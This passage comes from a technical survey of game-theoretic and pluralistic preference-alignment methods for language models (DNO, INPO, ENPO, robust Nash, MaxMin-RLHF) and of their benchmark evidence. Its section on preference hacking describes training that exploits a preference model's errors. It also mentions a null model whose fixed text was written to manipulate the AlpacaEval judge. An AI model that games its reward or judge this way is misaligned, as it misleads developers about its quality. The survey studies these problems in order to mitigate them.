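This follows because π_{t+1} maximises its win rate against π_t minus a KL penalty with coefficient 1/η, and keeping π_t unchanged would already achieve 1/2. But each policy can beat the previous one without the sequence approaching the equilibrium, as in the three-group example, where the policies circle.

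The third guarantee bounds the average squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update. The bound depends on the number of samples, the size of the policy class and how well the sampled pairs cover the relevant responses. It assumes the network can represent the exact update, and it is weak when coverage is poor.

### What the practical version of DNO changes

Estimating every win rate would take many comparisons, so Rosset and colleagues' experiments use a simpler procedure. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently reimplemented it and call it DNO-Prct. Each round has three steps:

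1. The current policy writes K responses to each prompt, and a stronger model supplies one more. An annotating model, such as GPT-4, rates all of them against a written rubric.
2. The developer keeps only pairs with a large enough rating gap and adds a decreasing share of pairs from earlier rounds.
3. The developer trains the policy on these pairs with DPO, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference.

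Tsai and colleagues describe the result as an iterative form of DPO that differs mainly in how it selects pairs. Because the method resets the reference each round, the penalty no longer keeps the model close to its original version.

The large rating gaps are meant to justify replacing DNO's soft targets with DPO's targets of 100%. Multiplying both g and g* by a constant c leaves the best policy unchanged. With c = 10, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives a target of σ(5) = 99.3%, close to 100%. A difference of 0.1 gives only 73%, so the developer discards such pairs. The approximation still matters because a target of exactly 100% has no finite solution, so how far the policy moves depends on when training stops as well as on the win rates.

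Replacing win rates with ratings is a larger change. A win rate against π_t changes with the policy. But if the annotating model rates each response independently of the other candidates, the rating stays the same from round to round and works as a fixed reward.

The practical version also uses finite samples and returns one selected model instead of the average. For these reasons, Tsai and colleagues conclude that it does not inherit DNO's guarantees. Their experiments suggest that its benefits come partly from sources other than DNO's theory. A length-corrected benchmark score fell by 6 to 10 points when they removed the stronger model's answers, removed the earlier pairs, or accepted only pairs in which the stronger model's answer wins. Changing the number of samples or the required gap changed the score by at most 2.4 points. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the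 stronger model and the judge, so its style may have influenced the scores.

The table compares the methods. "Frozen policy" means the current policy as it stood at the start of the round.

| Method | Opponent | Data per prompt in each round | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | Mixture of current and reference policies | One response from the policy, one from the mixture, one comparison | Single gradient steps, token-by-token mixture with fixed weight |
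| Online IPO | Current policy | Two responses, one comparison | Single gradient steps |
| IPO-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Two responses from the mixture, one comparison | Token-by-token mixture with fixed weight |
| SPPO | Frozen policy | K responses, all compared | log Z = η/2, win rates from K samples |
| INPO | Frozen policy | Pairs of responses, one label each | Finite number of sampled pairs |
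| DNO in theory | Frozen policy | Pairs from any source, with each response's win rate | Finite number of sampled pairs |
| DNO in practice | None, since ratings replace win rates | K responses and one from a stronger model, all rated | Ratings for win rates, DPO loss for soft targets |

### Responses that training never samples

A method that learns from the policy's own responses cannot learn about a good response that the policy almost never writes. This matters most when τ is small. In the fixed-point condition for the regularised equilibrium, the win-rate factor can be up to e^(1/τ) times larger for one response than for another. A response that is very unlikely under the reference policy can therefore be likely at the equilibrium, but the developer may need an exponentially large number of samples to find it.

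Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can have this problem even though it collects new responses in every round. They construct a game in which its policy stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)),

where n is the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds. With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, INPO fails in this game with at least 95% probability until it has used about 900 million samples. With τ = 0.1, the right side is less than one, so the result has no force. The construction is a worst case and does not show how often real prompts hide good responses in this way.

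Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy, the explorer, as an opponent that reveals parts of the game the data covers poorly. ENPO pairs the explorer's responses with responses from earlier versions of the main policy and estimates how often each would beat the current policy. The main policy then minimises a squared loss on differences between pairs, much like INPO's, plus a term that rewards it for keeping its own recent responses likely. This term stabilises training while the explorer searches elsewhere. An earlier exploration method for DPO instead lowers the probability of responses from the reference policy, so that the main policy itself tries new ones.

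In theory, ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, assuming, among other things, a finite set of policies that can represent nearly every exact update. With the same amount of computation, a simplified version outperformed the baselines that Nan and colleagues tested on an 8-billion-parameter model. But exploration helps only if the source of preferences can judge unfamiliar responses correctly.

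### Solving the game at inference time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for models whose parameters the developer cannot access. Its Best-of-Nash method samples N responses, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium among these candidates by linear programming. It then samples the final answer from that equilibrium.

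Suppose a model gives the three responses in the earlier example equally often. Eight samples include all three about 88% of the time, and the method then returns A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, however many copies of each it drew. When one response is missing, the method returns whichever of the other two wins their direct comparison. Each prompt requires 28 comparisons before the user receives an answer.

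Hosseini and colleagues also give a faster algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, which replaces the linear programme with optimistic self-play updates and returns the average policy. The average is easy to compute here because the policy consists of only N probabilities.

Their guarantees depend on two quantities. The first, ε, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of the language model's responses. The second, C, measures how well sampling covers the possible responses and equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With at least 4C · log(2/ε) samples, the best rival beats the Best-of-Nash policy by a margin of at most 3εC. They also construct cases in which no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

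For a model with 100 equally likely responses and a preference model with an error of only 0.001, the guarantee requires about 3,040 samples, or 4.6 million comparisons, and still allows a rival to win 65% of the time. The rarest possible response of a real language model is so improbable that the bound is uninformative. In experiments on three datasets, both methods clearly improved on the original model, and on a summarisation dataset they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. These results suggest that typical cases are much easier than the worst case.

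### Uncertain preferences

The methods so far assume that the preference model's output is correct. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an adversary choose both the rival policy and the preference table. The table must lie within a radius ρ of the estimated one, measured by the KL divergence between their probabilities, summed over all pairs. The robust policy maximises its worst-case payoff.

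For example, if preferences split 51–49 in favor of A over B, an adversary with ρ = 0.005 can set the true preference for A anywhere from about 46% to 56%. Suppose the policy outputs A with probability q and there is no KL penalty on the policies.

- Against a rival that always gives A, the worst case is a 56% preference for A, and the policy wins 0.44 + 0.06q.
- Against a rival that always gives B, the worst case is a 46% preference for A, and the policy wins 0.50 − 0.04q.

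The two are equal at q = 0.6, so the robust policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its win rate is at least 47.6% in every allowed case, compared with 46% for the ordinary equilibrium, which always gives A.

A robust policy therefore gives the minority's response some probability when the split is close, but only because the developer is unsure which side is the majority. The policy stops mixing responses as more data allows a smaller ρ. With the original ρ and a 60–40 split, the adversary cannot reverse the majority, so the robust policy always gives A.

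Finding the worst case is hard in general because the choice of rival and the choice of preferences interact. Ahmed and colleagues replace the problem with a four-player game. The additional players choose the preference table and the weight that discourages moving it away from the estimate. Apart from small truncation errors, the value of this game never exceeds the true robust value, and it falls short by at most ρ times the lowest allowed weight. The convergence proof requires this weight to be at least 1/(4τ). With ρ = 0.005, the possible shortfall is 0.0125 for τ = 0.1 but 0.125 for τ = 0.01, so the guarantee is much weaker when the penalty τ is small. As in plain self-play, the guarantee applies to the average policy.

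In small games with known preference tables, the robust policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt. Language-model judges also preferred it in five of six summarisation tests. Ahmed and colleagues note that these experiments do not verify the guarantee.

### Preference hacking

Training can exploit a preference model's errors on unfamiliar responses by favouring those the model wrongly rates as winners. This is called preference hacking. The KL penalty protects against this only imprecisely, because it measures how far the policy has moved, not how uncertain the preference model is about the responses the policy now produces.

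In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) consider every preference function that fits the data almost as well as the best one. A pessimistic policy maximises its lowest win rate across these functions. The idea is simple when applied to rewards. An unfamiliar response has a low worst plausible score, so the policy avoids it.

With preferences, the same idea can have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone prefers response 1 to response 2, and response 3 never appears in the data. If the rival gives response 3, then response 3 beats both others under the worst plausible preference function, and only a policy that also gives response 3 can tie. If the rival gives response 1, then response 1 beats response 3 under the worst plausible function. To guard against both cases, the pessimistic policy gives responses 1 and 3 half the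 time each. If people actually always prefer response 1 to response 3, a policy that always gives response 1 beats the pessimistic policy in 75% of comparisons.

Gupta and colleagues solve this by allowing only rivals that the data covers well. In the example, the rival can no longer give response 3, so the policy gives response 1. Their policy's win rate against every covered rival is at least 1/2 − 2√(Cε) under the true preferences, where ε limits how much the plausible preference functions differ on average over the data, and C sets how far a covered rival may depart from the data. Setting C = 4 covers any policy that gives no response more than twice as often as the data does. The guaranteed win rate is then 37% for ε = 0.001 and 10% for ε = 0.01.

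The pessimistic game is not symmetric, so a single model cannot play both sides. The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against an adversarial preference model, and a simpler variant, PRPO, uses a reward model instead. Neither lost quality during long training in tests on summarisation and general assistance, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash. DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning needed a strong KL penalty to avoid hacking, which limited their improvement. Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism, reached a similar win rate on general assistance, but its responses were much longer and more idiosyncratic, so using a preference model instead of a reward model does not prevent hacking.

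Exploring unfamiliar responses makes sense when the developer can collect reliable new judgements of them. When the dataset is fixed, pessimism is safer because it steers the model away from those responses.

### Searching for the preference model's errors

A developer who can collect more judgements still has to decide which comparisons to ask about. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train two policies to find comparisons that a preference model may get wrong. Since nobody has labelled the new responses, they measure the variance of predictions across an ensemble of preference models.

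Like Stackelberg learning from human feedback, their game has a leader and a follower, but the payoff is this variance instead of a win rate. The leader writes a response that should be easy to compare reliably. The follower sees it and writes an alternative that makes the models disagree as much as possible. Training the leader too stops the follower from relying on weaknesses in one fixed set of responses.

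With KL penalties of τ_L for the leader and τ_F for the follower, the game has a single equilibrium with a closed form. The follower's policy is

ω(y′ | y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | y) · exp(Var(y, y′) / τ_F).

The leader lowers the probability of responses that let the follower achieve a high penalised variance. Formenti and colleagues also prove that the final policies produced by a tabular algorithm approach this equilibrium at a linear rate.

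The ensemble's errors matter when its average prediction reverses a clear human preference. In small experiments with a synthetic source of true preferences, disagreement within the ensemble helped indicate prediction error, and the trained policies' outputs led to more of these reversals than the reference policies' outputs did.

Disagreement between preference models is different from disagreement between people. If annotators split evenly and the models have learned this well, all of them predict 50% and the variance of their predictions is zero. The search therefore targets gaps in the models' knowledge of preferences rather than questions on which people disagree. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake. Suppose people prefer y′ to y by 70% to 30%, and three models predict win rates for y of 55%, 60% and 65%. All three wrongly predict that most people prefer y, but the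 search is likely to miss the error because the variance is low.

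## Measured results against reward-model training

In published tests, game-theoretic methods often win more comparisons than DPO or reward-model training. But most of these tests change several things besides the objective, such as how often training collects new responses, which model supplies the labels, and whether the data includes a stronger model's answers. An AI judge picks the winner. The trained models have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

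### Nash-MD against RLHF

Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD-PG with RLHF in 2023, using summaries of Reddit posts. They started all models from the same supervised model and trained each for 10,000 steps. The reward model for the RLHF baseline and the preference model for the game methods were the same size and were trained on the same human comparisons. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each matchup, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

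The table shows how often each game-trained model beat the RLHF model. The last column uses the preference model from training as the judge and includes the KL penalty.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF, PaLM 2 | Win rate against RLHF, training preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| Mixture, 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% | 76.9% |
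| Mixture, 25% weight | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| Mixture, 37.5% weight | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| Mixture, 75% weight | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Starting model only | 14.8% | 16.7% |

Munos and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison, because the result also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models, and because they did not tune the methods thoroughly. The 59.8% win rate is also the best result from several mixing weights. Raising the weight from 12.5% to 25% lowers the win rate by 8 points, and raising it to 37.5% recovers 4 of them. This irregular pattern suggests that results vary by several points between training runs.

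The choice of judge matters even more. Self-play easily beat RLHF when judged by the preference model used to train it, but did no better than RLHF when judged by PaLM 2. The penalty may explain part of this difference. Even so, a model's win rate under its own training judge is weak evidence of what other judges would prefer.

The comparison among the game methods is cleaner because only the opponent differs. The preference model, KL coefficient and number of steps are the same, and every method learns from fresh responses. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the self-play model beat the one trained against the fixed starting model in 78.9% of comparisons, so a changing opponent clearly helped. This may have nothing to do with conflicting preferences. Once a policy beats the starting model almost every time, all its responses have win rates near 100%, and training has little signal for telling good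 responses from better ones. A policy that plays itself always wins half the time, so it keeps getting a useful signal. RLHF rewards have no such ceiling either, and the RLHF model beat the fixed-opponent model in 85.2% of comparisons.

### Separating the algorithm from the labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, varied the algorithm and the source of the labels separately. They trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with new prompts in each. The model wrote eight responses to every prompt, and training used the best and the worst. Depending on the run, either a Bradley-Terry reward model chose these two by score, or a preference model chose them in a knockout tournament, which takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

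GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions and compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Method | Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
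| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

On AlpacaEval, switching from iterative DPO to INPO adds 9.3 points with reward-model labels and 14.1 points with preference-model labels. Switching from the reward model to the preference model adds 0.2 points for iterative DPO and 5.0 for INPO. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the algorithm, and a smaller part comes from the preference model.

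INPO's lead with reward-model labels cannot come from handling conflicting preferences better. When the higher-scoring response always wins, there are no cycles and the highest-scoring response is the Condorcet winner, so without a KL penalty the game and reward maximisation have the same solution.

The loss function may explain some of INPO's lead, because its squared loss limits the gap between two responses even when all labels agree, and DPO's loss does not. Tuning may also contribute, because Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO but implemented iterative DPO and SPPO from published code. INPO's pull towards the original model contributes little, since removing it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.2 points with reward-model labels and 1.0 with preference-model labels.

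The lead was smaller when training started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been preference-tuned. With preference-model labels, iterative DPO scored 35.4% on AlpacaEval, SPPO 39.2% and INPO 41.8%. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, the averages for the three methods and the starting model were all within 0.7 points of one another.

### How much depends on tuning

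In their later study of ONPO, the optimistic version of self-play, Zhang and colleagues used the same supervised Llama model and preference model but different prompts. Iterative DPO scored 28.3% on AlpacaEval, SPPO 38.5%, INPO 44.2% and ONPO 48.6%. SPPO scored 5.7 points higher than it had in the INPO study, a larger difference than its 4.3-point lead over iterative DPO in that study. On Arena-Hard, ONPO scored 36.4% and INPO 37.0%, a difference well within sampling error. ONPO also fits two policies to each round's data instead of one, so it trains more on the same labels.

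Starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, iterative DPO scored 32.0% on AlpacaEval, SPPO 33.1%, INPO 35.3% and ONPO 42.8%. INPO's lead over iterative DPO was 3.3 points with this model, compared with 15.9 points with the supervised Llama model.

Tsai and colleagues got quite different results with SPPO. Both SPPO and an online form of DPO left the model scoring slightly lower than before training. They draw no conclusions about either method because they tuned only the learning rate. The two learning rates they tried gave win rates 5 to 10 points apart, a gap as large as many of the reported differences between algorithms.

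The step sizes are also far larger than the convergence theorems allow. In the notation of the earlier sections, INPO's experiments used η = 200 and τ of about 0.0017. For this τ, the theorem on INPO's final policy requires η to be at most 0.0033, about 60,000 times smaller than the value used. ONPO's experiments used values of η from 67 to 200, while its last-iterate theorem allows at most 1/8. With η = 200, if one response's win rate is 10 points higher than another's, the win-rate factor in an exact update multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^20, or about 485 million. Such an update would come close to a best reply to the previous policy.

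Selecting the best and worst responses also departs from the theory, because INPO's loss requires independent draws from the current policy. With selected pairs, the training target is the same gap in log-odds for every pair, however close the two responses are. Good benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that the model is near the equilibrium.

### COMAL with equal data and compute

Of these experiments, Liu and colleagues' work on COMAL comes closest to matching data and compute. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and a supervised version of Qwen2.5-7B on the 64,000 instructions in the UltraFeedback dataset, divided into six parts. They ran each iterative method for up to 18 rounds, or three passes over the instructions, which took about 100 hours on eight GPUs. For each instruction, the model wrote five responses, and training used the best and the worst.

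The iterative methods were COMAL, INPO and iterative IPO, which is a form of plain self-play. The only reward-based baseline was DPO, which made a single pass over responses from the starting model. The experiment included neither iterative DPO nor reinforcement learning with a reward model, so it compares the game-theoretic methods with one another more fairly than it compares them with reward-based training.

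The same source of preferences labeled the training data and judged the results. By its judgments, COMAL beat iterative IPO in 60.2% of comparisons when both started from Llama and 56.9% when both started from Qwen. Its win rates against DPO were 78.6% and 79.5%, respectively. Its lead over iterative IPO mostly disappeared when GPT-4 was the judge.

| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | Iterative IPO | INPO | COMAL |
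|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 48.6% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 53.5% |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 33.0% | 43.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 34.8% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 54.3% | 64.5% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

A more cautious training schedule could explain part of COMAL's lead with Llama. Iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated quickly after six rounds, so Liu and colleagues evaluated the versions from the sixth round. COMAL's first six rounds were an ordinary run of INPO. For the remaining twelve, Liu and colleagues moved the reference policy and cut the step size to a fiftieth of its earlier value. They did not test iterative IPO with the same reduction after six rounds. With Qwen, all methods kept the same step size throughout.

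Comparing iterative IPO with ordinary IPO also gives some indication of what fresh responses contribute. On Llama, ordinary IPO and the sixth-round version of iterative IPO had both seen each instruction once, but the iterative version had generated new responses after every update. It beat ordinary IPO 79.3% of the time under the training judge. Under GPT-4, it led by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. These gains may not come from fresh responses alone, because iterative IPO also changes its opponent and its reference policy each round.

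### Simulated disagreement without cycles

Liu and colleagues simulated disagreement among annotators by averaging the predictions of two Bradley-Terry reward models:

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ · σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y′)) + ½ · σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y′)).

The two models can disagree strongly, and in general no single Bradley-Terry model fits their average, but an equal mixture of two can never produce a majority cycle. Let a and b be y's score minus the other response's score under r₁ and r₂ respectively. A majority prefers y when σ(a) + σ(b) > 1. Since 1 − σ(b) = σ(−b), this means σ(a) > σ(−b), so a + b > 0. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher total r₁ + r₂.

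Unless there is a tie, every prompt therefore has a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium of the original game is to always give the response with the highest total. COMAL's theoretical advantage, convergence to a mixed equilibrium, did not matter here, so its higher win rates must have another explanation, such as more stable training. Weighting the two reward models 60–40 would have been enough to make cycles possible.

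The simulation still tests a milder kind of conflict. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the mixture ranks responses by Borda score, and this ranking can differ from the order of the totals. Liu and colleagues did not train such a model, so the experiment does not show how much the difference matters.

### The re-implementation of DNO

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published a re-implementation of DNO's practical version, using experiments from 2024. They divided UltraFeedback's prompts among three rounds. For each prompt, the current model wrote five responses and GPT-4o wrote a sixth, and GPT-4o rated all six from 0 to 6. They trained on pairs in which the preferred response scored at least 5, usually at least two points more than the other. In separate runs, a larger open-weight model rated the responses instead. The table gives the trained model's win rates against GPT-4o's answers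 on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the average length of the trained model's answers in characters.

| Model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| After one round of DNO | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| After three rounds | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| After three rounds, Llama 70B as rater | 40.1% | 47.5% | 3,185 |
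| DPO on existing responses | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, untuned | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| After three rounds of DNO | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| After three rounds, Mistral Large as rater | 16.3% | 17.8% | 7,699 |
| DPO on existing responses | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |

The tuned Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, so the two were roughly equal by the judge's ratings. It also scored higher than the untuned 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The full procedure took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs and used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. DPO on existing responses needed none of those calls, so the two methods were not compared with equal resources.

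Llama gained 7.3 of its 13.6 points in the first round, when all its own responses still came from the original model, so self-play had barely begun. GPT-4o's answers were also most useful in that round, averaging a rating of 4.86, compared with 3.28 for Llama's. By the second round, the two averages were almost equal.

With open-weight raters, Llama kept 62% of its length-corrected gain and Mistral kept 82%. Against an older GPT-4, the Llama run kept only 45% of its gain, while the Mistral run did as well as it had with GPT-4o's ratings. The rating step therefore does not require a proprietary model, but the runs don't show that the method works without a strong proprietary teacher, because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the sixth response.

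Tsai and colleagues ran ablations, leaving out or changing one component at a time. The results support a large role for the teacher, but only after the length correction.

| Variant of DNO on Llama | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
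| Only pairs where GPT-4o's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Removing GPT-4o's answers lowers the score by 6.9 points after the length correction but only 0.9 before it. The correction lowers the scores of all four variants but raises the full method's score, even though the full method gives the longest answers. Its score should have fallen if the judge simply favoured long answers. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated the correction for answers of this length.

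These are all single runs, and nearly the same settings produced noticeably different scores. With five samples and a required gap of two points, the full method scored 45.3% in the main run, 43.9% in the run for the ablation table, and 37.7% in another series with separate code and a limit on training steps. This 7.6-point range is about as large as the effects of the ablations.

Tsai and colleagues did not fine-tune the starting models directly on GPT-4o's answers, a control that could help separate the effect of the teacher from that of the preference training. They trained their supervised baseline on responses from older models, many of which they consider weaker than Llama 3.1 8B. They cite an earlier study in which supervised training on GPT-4's answers outperformed several methods that learn from AI feedback.

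### Length, leakage and the null model

AI judges tend to favour longer answers. A model trained on an AI judge's verdicts or ratings can therefore learn to write longer answers, which will raise its score on a benchmark with a similar judge. AlpacaEval's length correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one predictor, and estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. This estimate is least reliable when the lengths are very different. After three rounds of DNO, Mistral's answers were more than five times as long as before, so its corrected score depends heavily on the regression.

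A judge may also favour a model that learned from the judge's own answers or ratings, a bias known as preference leakage. The risk is high in Tsai and colleagues' main runs, where GPT-4o was teacher, rater, judge and opponent. In each round, GPT-4o's answer was the preferred one in 23% to 67% of the training pairs. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from resembling GPT-4o more closely. Tsai and colleagues cite a study that measured how much judges favour related models. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and 3% to 9% when judge and generator only belonged to the same model family. These scores come from other experiments, so they cannot simply be subtracted from DNO's results.

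A high score on AlpacaEval 2.0 does not by itself establish that a model's answers are good. According to Tsai and colleagues, a null model reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on the benchmark, higher than any of the trained models above. A null model ignores the prompt and always returns the same text, which in this case its designers wrote to manipulate the judge. This result is not evidence that the trained models manipulate the judge.

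AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also don't directly measure the goal of the game, because they compare every model with one fixed opponent. In the three-group example, suppose a benchmark's reference answer is always B. A policy that always gives A scores 65% and the equilibrium policy scores 50%, even though a rival that always gives C would beat the first policy 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about COMAL's results on Arena-Hard. A more direct test would be to train a new rival to beat the finished model.

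### Whether annotators disagreed

The case for the game concerns people who want different things, but few of these experiments involve such people.

| Experiment | Source of training preferences | Conflict between annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Preference model trained on human comparisons | Possible, but not measured | PaLM 2 Large |
| INPO and ONPO | One reward model or preference model | Not identified | GPT-4 Turbo |
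| COMAL | Equal mixture of two reward models | Simulated, without cycles | The same mixture, and GPT-4 |
| DNO re-implementation | Ratings from one AI model | None between people | GPT-4o |

Only Munos and colleagues, in the Nash-MD experiment, trained their preference model directly on a set of human comparisons. They did not report whether the annotators disagreed systematically or whether their preferences formed cycles. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test cyclic preferences. Swamy and colleagues tested deliberately cyclic preferences, but only in a small choice problem and simulated robot control.

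A higher win rate under one judge also cannot show that a method is fairer to different groups. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and the new model wins 60% of comparisons overall. It might win 60% in each group, or 75% in the larger group and none in the smaller one. To tell these cases apart, researchers need separate win rates for each group, based on judgements by its own members.

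## Keeping several preference sources apart

A pooled preference function records how often annotators prefer one response to another, but not who they are. Once a developer has merged everyone's comparisons, no algorithm can identify whose preferences the trained model overrides. Several methods therefore keep track of which person or group made each comparison, or which criterion it was about.

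### What pooling loses

Suppose group g supplies a share s_g of the comparisons, and a randomly drawn member prefers y to y′ with probability P_g(y ≻ y′). The pooled preference function is a weighted sum:

P(y ≻ y′) = Σ_g s_g · P_g(y ≻ y′).

Very different patterns of group preference can produce the same pooled result. Suppose one group supplies 60% of the comparisons and another supplies 40%. If 60% of each group prefer A to B, then 60% of the pooled comparisons favor A. The figure is the same if everyone in the larger group prefers A and everyone in the smaller group prefers B. A policy that always gives A disappoints 40% of each group in the first case and the whole smaller group in the second.

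Group labels can also reveal strong preferences. In the earlier example where every pair split evenly, a developer who could identify the 19.9% with a strong favourite would see that favourite win 99.3% of its comparisons within that group. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the labels are unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee available without labels.

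### Training for the worst-served group

The best-known early proposal, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), is to train for whichever group is worst off. The paper begins with what it calls an impossibility theorem, which sets a lower limit on how much a group loses under a policy tuned on a single pooled reward, compared with the policy that would be best for that group alone. The limit grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

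With two groups, the reason is that the pooled preference differs from group 1's by (1 − s₁) times the difference between the groups. If 80% of annotators always prefer A and 20% always prefer B, the pooled figure of 80% for A is 20 points from the larger group's preference and 80 points from the smaller group's. The size of the published limit is less certain. The limit is proportional to ε(1 − s), where ε measures how distinctive the group is, but the proof sketch squares the reward error, which would give the smaller quantity ε²(1 − s)².

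The theorem's name also overstates what is wrong with a single reward. If two groups have different best policies, any single policy must fall short for at least one of them, however many reward models the developer trains. The max-min policy is no exception, but it chooses differently who bears the loss:

max_π min_g E_{y∼π}[r_g(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r_g is group g's reward. The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by the person who is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues don't require group labels. They infer the groups as follows:

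1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's comparisons.
2. Retrain each model on the comparisons of its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. In each round of reinforcement learning, find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and update the policy towards that group's reward.

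The first two steps are a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. They require annotator identities, several comparisons from each person and a number of groups chosen in advance.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the test shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when it could be satisfied with little loss to the majority.

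A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. The algorithm had sorted all the simulated annotators into the correct groups by its fourth iteration. A single reward model's accuracy on the second group's preferences fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, worse than guessing, as that group's share of the data fell from half to one eleventh. The next table shows win rates against the untuned model, averaged over three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 as the judge.

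| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The max-min models appear to have learned from equal groups, so the second row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the difference for the second group is only about four points, which is within sampling error for 50 test prompts per pair of groups.

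### When one group dominates

The main objection to max-min training is that one extreme group can decide the outcome. Suppose 99% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.3, and the other 1% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. The small group is worse off than the large group under every policy, so the rule always chooses B. Each person in the large group loses 0.7 so that each person in the small group can gain 0.1.

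Fitted rewards make this worse because they have no natural zero, so subtracting ten points from all of one group's rewards is enough to make that group the worst off under every policy. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out that without normalisation, a reward function that is lower than all the others for every response will largely determine the policy. They therefore subtract from each reward a constant calculated from the reference policy, so that shifting a group's scores has no effect.

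With rewards normalised this way, the max-min policy is a weighted geometric mixture of the policies tuned separately for each group. A developer can therefore train one policy per group and then fit only the weights, without further reinforcement learning. Such mixtures make compromise responses more likely. If one group's policy gives responses A, B and C 90%, 1% and 9% of the time, and the other's gives them 1%, 90% and 9% of the time, an equal mixture gives C 32% of the time. Wang and colleagues report results on a 7-billion-parameter model that match or exceed those of MaxMin-RLHF with much less computation.

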